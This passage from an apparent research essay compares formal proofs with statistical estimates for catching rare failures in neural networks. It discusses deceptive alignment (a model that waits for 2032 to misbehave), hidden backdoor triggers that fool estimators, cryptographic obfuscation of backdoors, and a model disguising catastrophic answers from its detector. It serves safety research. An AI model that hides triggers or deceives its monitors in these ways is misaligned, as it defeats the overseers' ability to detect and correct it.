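An accurate estimate of a network's average behaviour can still miss the failures that matter most. Suppose people use a system a billion times a day, and it fails catastrophically in one use out of a billion. The average looks excellent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe each day is 63%. To keep the chance of any such failure in a year below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the 3/N rule, showing this through testing would take about 110 trillion runs without a failure, which is about 300 years of ordinary use.

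### The case for proof

An average also does not show where the failures lie. Of two systems with the same failure rate, one might fail on scattered inputs that nobody would send twice, while the other might fail whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it repeatedly and share it. Attackers also search for failures much more efficiently than random testing does, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with adversarial examples.

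If a proof covers every input in a set S, an attacker can't find a failure in S. The proof stays valid when people start using the system differently, because it doesn't depend on how likely each input is. It also doesn't depend on where the weights came from. If a malicious supplier designed them, a sound verifier may return "unknown", but it returns "true" only when the property holds, apart from the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited. A heuristic estimator returns a number either way, and readers can't tell from that number whether someone chose the weights to make it inaccurate.

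This argument is strongest for systems like the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have a precise specification and are small enough to verify. For a chatbot, S would have to contain every possible prompt, and the specification would have to define a harmful answer. The certificates for GPT-2 did not cover even one reworded prompt. Without an estimate, such systems currently have no guarantee.

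### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to show up in random tests. (This is Gabriel Wu, who also built the estimator for networks that find the largest of ten numbers.) They call the problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the goal is to estimate

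Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare event was the model giving one particular token, out of 48,262, the highest score as the next token. The inputs came from eight hand-written distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, random Spanish words and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. In each distribution, tokens at different positions are independent.

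The true probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The 256 target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. For example, suppose a token is the model's top output only when three positions each hold a particular word, and each word independently appears in its position once in 1,000 inputs. The event then has probability 10⁻⁹. If the new distribution puts each word in place half the time, the event happens in 1/8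 of the samples, and each of these has weight (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. The weighted average is 1/8 · 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, which is the correct probability.

Finding a good q is the hard part. One method uses gradients to measure how much each word at each position raises the target's score, then makes the words that raise it more likely. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a token that gets the top score only when the last two words match. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one word at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find such combinations.

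Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find inputs that cause the event, as both of those methods do. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or output scores, and calculates how often the event would happen under that distribution. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence to the activations just before the output scores. It splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial activation lists. Sorting the first parts lets it count the pairs that produce the target token without checking each one.

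Suppose the target wins only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each part takes its unusual value about 6.55 times, and the two probably never coincide. But pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 4.3 billion pairs, and the target wins in about 6.55 × 6.55 = 43 of them, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸. This is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and the dependence may matter most for these unusual values.

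In the 2024 tests, both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of words matter more in larger models. QLD did better than a simple Gaussian fit to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That fit was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

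### How the ranking depends on the scoring

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many of the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities.

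Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. Their score stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

Another method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many lists of activations and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's top prediction. It then copies those lists, varies the copies at random, and repeats the selection. If each stage keeps one list in ten, nine stages are enough to reach an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

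Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The staged method was closer to the truth on average but less consistent from token to token. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method had the best score on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than the staged method.

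A method that tends to overestimate may be better for a safety test, because an overestimate causes a false alarm while an underestimate hides a failure. But QLD is not guaranteed to overestimate. It does so here because of how the activations of these models are related, and its independence assumption could produce underestimates in another model. The staged method also assumes independence, since it draws activations from a fitted distribution with independent coordinates. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to the poor fit of that distribution's tails.

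The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency is typically off by about 50%.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could block it. Realistic failures involve long answers or a series of actions, and Wu and Hilton suggest defining such events with a second model. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its answer with "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs. This makes the event precise, but the estimator then has to analyse both models together.

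### Rare events in random networks

QLD uses only the last layer and fits its distribution to samples, so it is at most a first step towards estimating rare events from a network's weights. Wu and colleagues, who developed the cumulant method for random networks, ran a test that uses all the layers and no samples. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this function's input exceeds 3.

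Tracking cumulants up to the third order took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695 (about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴). The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have a relative error of about 1,000% at those probabilities, and would need about 6.3 million runs to reduce it to 30%. The cumulant method outperformed every other method in the test until the probability fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

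This advantage over sampling is much larger than the one for ordinary averages on the same networks. Sampling provides information about a rare event only through the few runs in which it happens, while the cumulant method calculates the shape of the whole distribution and gets the tail from that. The result depends on a few cumulants being enough to determine the shape, which is plausible for random weights and Gaussian inputs, but a trained network can have a tail that those cumulants barely reflect.

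### Triggers that testers cannot reproduce

A model might behave well only while it believes it is being trained or tested, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that silently checks whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves as its developers want until then, and does something completely different afterwards.

To trigger this misbehaviour in a test, testers need an input that looks to the model as if it comes from 2032. They could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that the rest of the news does not fit. With a good estimator, they would need only a distribution that contains a convincing input. They could randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure about. The estimator might then identify three neurons that each check one detail, and detect that the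 model misbehaves if all three fire together, without having to identify which inputs make each neuron fire. Developers could then select or train models to reduce the estimate.

Testers could specify a distribution without being able to sample from it. For example, a model might fail only on inputs whose cryptographic hash starts with a long row of zeros. Nobody can find such an input in reasonable time, but an estimator could in principle analyze the distribution of all such inputs.

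The testers still have to think of a distribution that includes the trigger. A member of Hilton's audience asked how they would do that when the trigger might be something nobody would predict. Hilton replied that randomising enough details might be sufficient, and conceded that adversarial training has the same difficulty.

A very wide distribution also makes the probabilities very small. If each of the three details is convincing in one out of 10,000 random versions, the model misbehaves on one input in 10¹². An estimator with a typical error of 10⁻⁸ would miss this unless it detected the three checks and multiplied their probabilities. False alarms are also a problem, because a wide distribution contains many strange inputs that could cause harmless mistakes. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident.

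### When the parts conspire

The presumption of independence is most likely to fail when someone has chosen the weights to defeat it. In the earlier example, 400 unrelated neurons that each add or subtract 0.1 typically total about 2 in either direction. If an attacker adjusts the preceding layers so that all 400 neurons subtract whenever a certain trigger appears, the total becomes −40, enough to switch off a safety check.

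If the trigger appears in one input in a billion, it hardly changes the statistics that an estimator tracks. The covariance between any two of the neurons rises by about 10⁻¹¹, and the variance of the total rises from 4 to 4.0000016. An estimator that treats the total as Gaussian places −40 at 20 standard deviations from the mean and gives it a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. The true probability is 10⁻⁹, which is 80 orders of magnitude higher.

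A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has built into a network. The attacker knows the trigger, so its rarity among ordinary inputs does not protect against an attack. Training could also produce something similar without an attacker, if a model that behaves well only when tested scores better than one that misbehaves openly. ARC therefore wants to break a network into parts that are simple enough to be harmless individually and unable to coordinate. Looking at neurons one at a time would not achieve this, because the problem lies in how they interact.

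If someone points out the trigger, the estimator can treat inputs with and without it separately and get the right answer. It is harder to say whether anyone can find the trigger by studying the weights.

### What finished weights can hide

Cryptography suggests that an attacker can hide a backdoor from everyone who sees only the finished network. The tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its workings are unreadable. More precisely, if two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible. A neural network can carry out any program obfuscated this way.

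A standard kind of cryptographic argument shows how this can hide a backdoor. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 bits, which no efficient procedure can distinguish from truly random ones. Now compare three programs, padded to the same length:

| Program | When it misbehaves |
|---|---|
| harmless | never |
| inert | when G(x) = y, where y is a random string of 256 bits |
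| backdoored | when G(x) = y, where y = G(s) for a secret password s |

G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random y is almost certainly not among them. The inert program therefore never misbehaves, and its obfuscated version looks like the harmless program's. The inert and backdoored programs differ only in y, and no efficient procedure can distinguish a random y from one that G produced, so the obfuscated versions of the harmless and backdoored programs look alike too.

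Any efficient method given only the finished program must therefore treat the two almost identically. A random input has only about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of being the password, so an average-case estimate of almost zero is accurate for both, but it offers no protection against someone who knows the password.

Formal verification does not solve this either. A verifier that could prove the harmless program safe would distinguish it from the backdoored one, which has no valid proof of safety. A sound and efficient verifier therefore has to return "unknown" for both. That result at least warns the user, whereas the estimate of almost zero looks reassuring. The developer of the harmless program could base a safety proof on a record of how the program was made.

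Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, note that people can obfuscate arbitrary AI models in the worst case. They cite Goldwasser and colleagues on planting undetectable backdoors, and ARC researchers on backdoor defence. This rules out a method that works on all finished weights, however they were produced, but it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything so thoroughly.

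ARC proposes running a program during training that would record each new thing the network learns and pass it to the estimator as advice. If the network later relies on a scientific fact that no human knows, the estimator would have that fact too. ARC believes that extracting all this from the finished weights would be infeasible, but that recording it during training may be possible. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimates for trained or maliciously chosen weights will require access to the process that produced those weights.

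This plan does not help someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier, unless the supplier can prove the training record is genuine. It could also fail inside an honest company that keeps building on a model it first trained years earlier, because there is no record of how that model learned. The company might have to train a new one from scratch.

### Does every striking behaviour have an explanation?

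A training record can help only if it contains the reason for the network's behaviour. The no-coincidence principle, on which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies, holds that such reasons always exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* traces the idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and turns it into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information, so that the input can be recovered from the output. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that none of them does is about

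(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have property P, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The reason is obvious here, and the conjecture is that whenever a circuit has property P, there is a reason that a computer can check.

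To state it exactly, there is an efficient program V that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Efficient" and "reasonable" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP. The 1% allowance lets V accept good reasons that are not proofs. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. For inputs that end in n zeros, the last n bits of the output then depend only on the middle n bits of the input. Each of the 2ⁿ settings of these middle bits makes the last n output bits all zero with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that none does is about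 37%. V has to accept this explanation, even though many circuits that fit it do not have property P.

ARC first tried simpler versions, including one about circuits that output 1 on every input. But V could check this well enough without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Property P avoids this problem because, for large n, random tests would almost never find an output that ends in n zeros, whether or not one exists.

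ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance. If someone refuted the conjecture, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

The conjecture is that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it. It is therefore compatible with obfuscation. The original, readable version of an obfuscated program may be excellent advice, but someone who has only the obfuscated version cannot recover it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, but these are still only about whether advice exists.

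### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson looked for neural networks that could play the same role as circuits with random gates. Judging whether a property is surprising requires a baseline of networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs.

They show that very wide random networks behave this way as depth grows only if the non-linear function in each neuron averages zero over a standard Gaussian input. An ordinary ReLU averages about 0.4, so two unrelated inputs have activations with a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep network, the correlation approaches 1, and all inputs of the same length get nearly the same output. Subtracting 0.4 from every ReLU's output makes correlations shrink from layer to layer instead. The function tanh, which runs from −1 to 1 and is symmetric around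 zero, has the same effect.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n. A network has the rare property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output with all n numbers negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

The property as written does not seem rare enough. Each output number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a random network has on average one input that makes this happen. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have no such input. V would have to accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of all networks, which is impossible. Requiring only the first half of the output numbers to be negative would fix this, because a random network would then have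 2^(n/2) such inputs on average, and it would be surprising for a network to have none.

Another weakness is that Dunbar and Aaronson prove less independence than is known for reversible circuits. The remaining dependence shrinks only as a power of the width, so a network might have to be exponentially wide to match the circuits. Their result also concerns random weights, whereas the surprising behaviour that ARC ultimately wants to explain comes from training.

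### Can anyone find the explanations?

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left because they doubted that its plan could succeed. They considered the no-coincidence principle plausible but uncertain. One possible exception to the principle is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC had looked for a simple reason for it to be true and found none.

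The theorist worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain only the result. Anyone explaining the model has to accept such facts as given. But if they also accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", they miss the deception they are supposed to find. Nobody at ARC had a rule for deciding which facts to accept as given.

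A related problem is deciding what to explain. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might then spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for safety. The search has to run alongside training without using too much compute, so it cannot explain everything that has an explanation.

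Explanations that refer to goals can also fail to distinguish protecting something from faking the evidence that it is safe. The simplest explanation for the food on a shop's shelves is that competent people are trying to keep them full, and an explanation of an AI system that guards a diamond will probably need to refer to goals too. But "the system wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" is equally true of a system that protects the diamond and of one that tampers with the camera.

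ARC's executive director replied to these objections in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a network that plays chess. An estimator should be able to work out from the weights how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning. The explanation may take as given only facts about inputs from the outside world, and it should use the simplest facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

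ARC also believes that it no longer has to decide in advance what to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, which the computer learns during training. The estimator would handle minor details with more computing time, so the explanation would not need to include them.

These replies make the plan clearer but more ambitious, since the explanation now has to cover everything the network has learned. ARC does not yet have a worked example to support them. The reply about the guarding system was more modest. If an AI system builds another one, ARC's methods would not guarantee anything about the second system and would only be available to help align it.

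ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has an explanation. The director is less confident in a riskier assumption, that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and considers it less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

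## What is gained by combining the two kinds of guarantee?

Several methods combine proofs with estimates, and they differ in what they prove, what they estimate and what the user gives up in return.

### Computing the structure and estimating the rest

An analyst who understands part of a network can calculate the effect of that part exactly and treat the rest as noise. Mathematicians have long used a similar split. Tao's *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes* describes it for sets of whole numbers. The mathematician defines which sets count as structured and which as random-looking, then shows that any set that isn't random-looking correlates with a structured one. Repeatedly subtracting that structure separates the original set into a structured part and a random-looking error. Green and Tao used this approach to prove that the primes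 contain evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

In these theorems, mathematicians also prove that the random-looking error barely affects the quantity they care about. Nobody has such a proof for trained networks. An analyst who splits partly trained weights this way, as Wu and colleagues suggest, can only estimate the effect of the random-looking part.

In the earlier example with four layers of 256 neurons and weights of 1/16 or −1/16, interval bounds allow an input error to grow by a factor of 65,536. An analyst who assumes that the signs in different layers are unrelated can estimate the size of the matrix product's entries without multiplying the matrices. This estimate puts the worst-case growth at about 13, so the assumption about the weights removes the factor of about 5,000. The factor of 13 between the worst input error and a typical one remains.

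Now suppose training has added 3/256 to every weight, so each weight is 19/256 or −13/256. The shift is less than a fifth of a typical weight, but it has the same sign everywhere. If all 256 inputs are too high by ε, the shift alone raises every neuron in the first layer by 3ε, and the effect triples with each further layer.

The analyst can follow this with two numbers per layer. Let T be the expected squared length of the list of errors, and let a be the expected squared size of the part that all neurons share. For independent input errors of size 1, T starts at 256 and a at 1. Each layer changes them to

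T′ = T + 9a and a′ = T/256 + 9a.

The terms with 9a come from the shift, and the others come from treating the rest of the weights as noise. After four layers, T is about 8,561, so a typical output error is √(8,561/256) ≈ 5.8.

| How the analyst treats the weights | Growth over four layers |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | about 65,536 |
| Everything as noise | 1.07 |
| Shift calculated exactly, the rest as noise | 5.8 |

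The true typical growth is also about 5.8, apart from small chance variation. The estimate that leaves out the shift is more than five times too low, and the interval bound is as loose as before.

Results for a trained network are similar. Gross and colleagues studied a network that finds the largest of four numbers, and tried to limit the differences within a row of the product of its four error matrices. By bounding one matrix at a time, they could show only that these differences are at most 97, while the largest actual difference is 1.85. If the errors are unrelated, the entries of the 64 by 64 product have a typical size of about 0.17, and the largest difference within any row should be a little over 1. This estimate is much closer to the actual value than the bound is, but it is too low and cannot be used in a proof.

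What counts as noise also depends on the question. Tao gives examples like the set of all n for which the fractional part of √2·n² is below 0.1. Whether n is in this set is unrelated to whether n + L is, for any fixed L. But the memberships of n, n + L and n + 2L are related when all three are considered together, so an analyst who checks only pairs would wrongly treat the set as random.

Hilton suggests describing a network's structure as a probability distribution from which its weights look like a random draw. In the example, this distribution would make each weight 3/256 plus or minus 1/16. Hilton doubts that the idea works exactly as stated, because a network might first scramble its weights with a function that is hard to reverse and then compute with the result. The useful description would then be of the scrambled numbers, not the weights.

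A more cautious analyst can measure the remainder instead of assuming that it is noise. Suppose f is the network's output and g is an approximation whose average the analyst can calculate exactly. The average of f is then the average of g plus the average of f − g, and only the second term needs sampling. If f − g has a hundredth of the variance of f, this takes a hundredth as many runs as sampling f directly for the same precision. The usual statistical guarantee holds even if the analyst has misunderstood the network, although the method may then not reduce the number of runs. The result is not a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

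### Sampling inside a verifier

Verifiers lose much of their precision in the middle of a network, where loose bounds on early neurons loosen the bounds on later ones. The bounds are already loose before training, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) gives this as the reason earlier methods of certified training needed a long warm-up phase to tighten them.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces these ranges with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random points from the set S and records the lowest and highest sum that each neuron reaches. A linear-relaxation verifier such as CROWN then uses these values to draw the two lines around each ReLU, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

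They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

| Method | Lower limit on the output | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |
| Interval bounds | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges | −34.4 | 24.2 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges and an added allowance | −34.9 | 24.3 |

If the specification required the output to stay above −40, CROWN alone, without splitting the problem into cases, would return "unknown", while the version with sampled ranges would report that the property holds.

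In exchange, the result is no longer certain. A sampled range can be too narrow, because the most extreme input is probably not in the sample. Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees, of different strength. The weaker one states that, with confidence ψ, the final bound is correct for at least a share R of the points in S. For a single neuron, they require

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R

samples, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence and R = 0.999. This standard formula covers only one end of the range, and covering both ends at once takes about 6,600 samples.

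With more neurons, the requirement rises quickly, because all the ranges have to be right together. For m neurons, the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

for each neuron, with fresh samples every time. For the four ReLU neurons in the example, this is about 24,000 samples each, although Marzari and colleagues use 10,000 and give the same confidence. For 1,000 neurons, it is about 11.5 million each.

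The stronger guarantee covers every point in S. To obtain it, Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by an allowance, which they calculate from the gaps between the most extreme samples using extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If each end of a range has a chance p of being wrong, all m ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 99% confidence with 1,000 neurons, p can be at most 0.000005.

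This guarantee depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution near its ends, and on having enough samples to reveal that shape. Even in the small example, one neuron can reach 7, but its widened range stops at 6.99. Applied directly to the network's output, the method gives an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89. The final bounds in the table are still correct because the linear relaxation leaves enough slack to cover these small errors. This slack is the main advantage of sampling inside a verifier over sampling only the output.

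With more inputs, the errors can be much larger than the slack. In the original four-layer network, 10,000 random input errors would typically move an output by at most 2.2ε, while an attacker can move it by about 13ε. A random point has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of even matching the attacker's sign in every input. The samples therefore contain almost no direct evidence about the region that matters most for security, and the guarantee for all of S depends on the extrapolation.

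On networks that classify digits and small photographs, Marzari and colleagues certified perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods did, and up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did. The last figure compares a probabilistic guarantee with a certain one. They also gave answers, with at least 99% confidence, for competition instances that leading formal verifiers had failed to settle. They present their method as a complement to formal verification for difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues make a similar trade in their GPT-2 certificates, replacing a strict error allowance with one estimated from samples.

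### Averaging the network over noise

Randomized smoothing uses an average to guarantee something about every small perturbation. As described at the start, it adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the label that the network gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the winning label. If p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

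σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, which gives the safe distance of 0.64 in the earlier example with σ = 0.5.

The proof considers the least favourable network possible. When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The winning label loses ground fastest if its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards that boundary. After a shift of length d, the label's probability is then

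Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which reaches one half when d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For any other region with the same p, the label keeps at least this much probability.

This argument holds for every possible classifier, so it needs no information about the weights. Incidental interactions therefore add no error terms, however large the network is. However, p has to be estimated by sampling, which takes many runs. The table shows the distance that smoothing can certify with 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5 in the best case, when every run gives the same label.

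| Runs, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many runs increases the distance by a factor of only about 2.5. The distance also grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but raising σ means the network has to recognise noisier images, which usually lowers its accuracy.

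The distance measures the length of the whole change, not the change per pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so if every value changes by the same amount, that amount can be at most 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the limit is about 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness level.

The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, and a single run of the original network can still fail on a slightly altered image.

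A mechanistic estimate of p could in principle replace the runs. The noise is Gaussian, as in the experiments on random networks, but the weights are trained, so the known estimators do not apply. An error in p would also change the certified distance. If the true value is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.93, the distance is calculated as 0.74 instead of 0.64, and the extra 0.10 is unproven.

### Allowing a small share of failures

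Another option is to weaken the claim. A network is probabilistically robust at an image if at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations within distance ε change the label it assigns. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes training for this property as a compromise between worst-case and average-case robustness.

The weighted sum of 784 pixels from the explanation of adversarial examples shows how much the change can reduce the margin needed to keep the label. Suppose each weight has size m and the perturbation moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. The table gives the required margin.

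| Perturbations the label must survive | Method | Margin needed, in units of εm |
|---|---|---|
| All | exact calculation | 784 |
| All but one in a million | proof, using Hoeffding's inequality | 147 |
| All but one in a million | estimate, treating the sum as Gaussian | 77 |

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its average. Excluding one perturbation in a million reduces the margin that the proof requires by more than 80%. A classifier that needs a smaller margin has more freedom to fit the ordinary images, so excluding those rare perturbations should reduce accuracy less than requiring full robustness would.

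The same calculation can work for a whole network if a verifier first finds a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin. Marzari and colleagues describe an earlier method, PROVEN, that combines linear relaxations with probability inequalities in this way. The probability statement is then proven if the perturbations follow the stated distribution. But the linear bound still has to hold for every perturbation in the region, so any looseness in the relaxation remains.

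Sampling can support a claim about the failure share without a relaxation. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that the share is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs per image, all without a failure. This may be feasible for a few important inputs but would take a lot of compute for a whole dataset.

Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case verification fails to distinguish a region with a single bad perturbation from one with a large cluster of failures, because the verifier rejects both. For random disturbances such as sensor noise, the share of failures is more informative to an engineer than the rejection. But a classifier with a margin of 147 still fails against the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts the sum by the full 784.

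### Searching for the worst distribution

So far the input distribution has been fixed. ARC has described a training scheme that searches for a bad distribution and uses an average only within it. The scheme has three parts: the model M, a distribution D over inputs x, and a catastrophe detector C that outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 otherwise. One optimiser adjusts D to raise the failure rate while another adjusts M to lower it:

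minimise over M the maximum over D of E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D.

As an example of a detector, ARC suggests a system of several language models that carefully investigate whether an answer is suspicious.

If D could be any distribution, the search could put all the probability on the worst input. The maximum average would then equal the worst case, and a value of zero would mean that no input leads to a catastrophe. In practice the search would be imperfect but, as with the model that waits for 2032, it only has to find a distribution that sometimes includes the trigger, not the trigger itself.

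That advantage disappears if the failure rate has to be measured by sampling. Suppose the current D triggers one failure in a billion inputs, and each training step uses a million runs. Only about one step in a thousand would contain a failure, and the other steps would give neither optimiser any information about the failures. A good mechanistic estimate would be above zero at every step. Gradient descent could also optimise that estimate directly, as in the small training experiment of Wu and colleagues.

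*Returning to ARC*, an essay by ARC's executive director, explains why ARC wants more than ordinary training against bad behaviour. Developers can penalise the failures they see in training, but the model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. The director hopes that explanations of how a model works would predict its behaviour on new inputs, and that developers could train against the predicted failures.

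The search puts unusual demands on the estimator. ARC's matching sampling principle applies to average accuracy over randomly chosen questions, provided that nobody has selected them adversarially. In this scheme, one optimiser searches for distributions with a high estimated failure rate, so it will favour those where the estimate is too high. Developers can catch many of these errors by sampling. If the estimate is 1% and the true rate is close to zero, a thousand runs will usually reveal the error.

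Underestimates of the failure rate are harder to detect than overestimates. If the estimate is 10⁻¹² and the true rate is 10⁻⁸, a million runs will almost certainly show no failure at either rate. Training can also introduce underestimates, because the optimiser that adjusts M can lower the estimated rate either by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. The estimator therefore has to remain accurate for weights that training has selected for a low estimate.

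The detector can fail as well. ARC notes that a model smarter than its detector could disguise a catastrophic answer, and even a perfect estimate of the detector's output would not reveal this. ARC's long-term idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to detect when an answer looks good for the wrong reasons. According to ARC's overview of its research, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

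### Proving that an estimator is usually right

A theorem can also bound the errors of an estimation method without proving any single estimate. Wu and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error averaged over wide networks with random weights.

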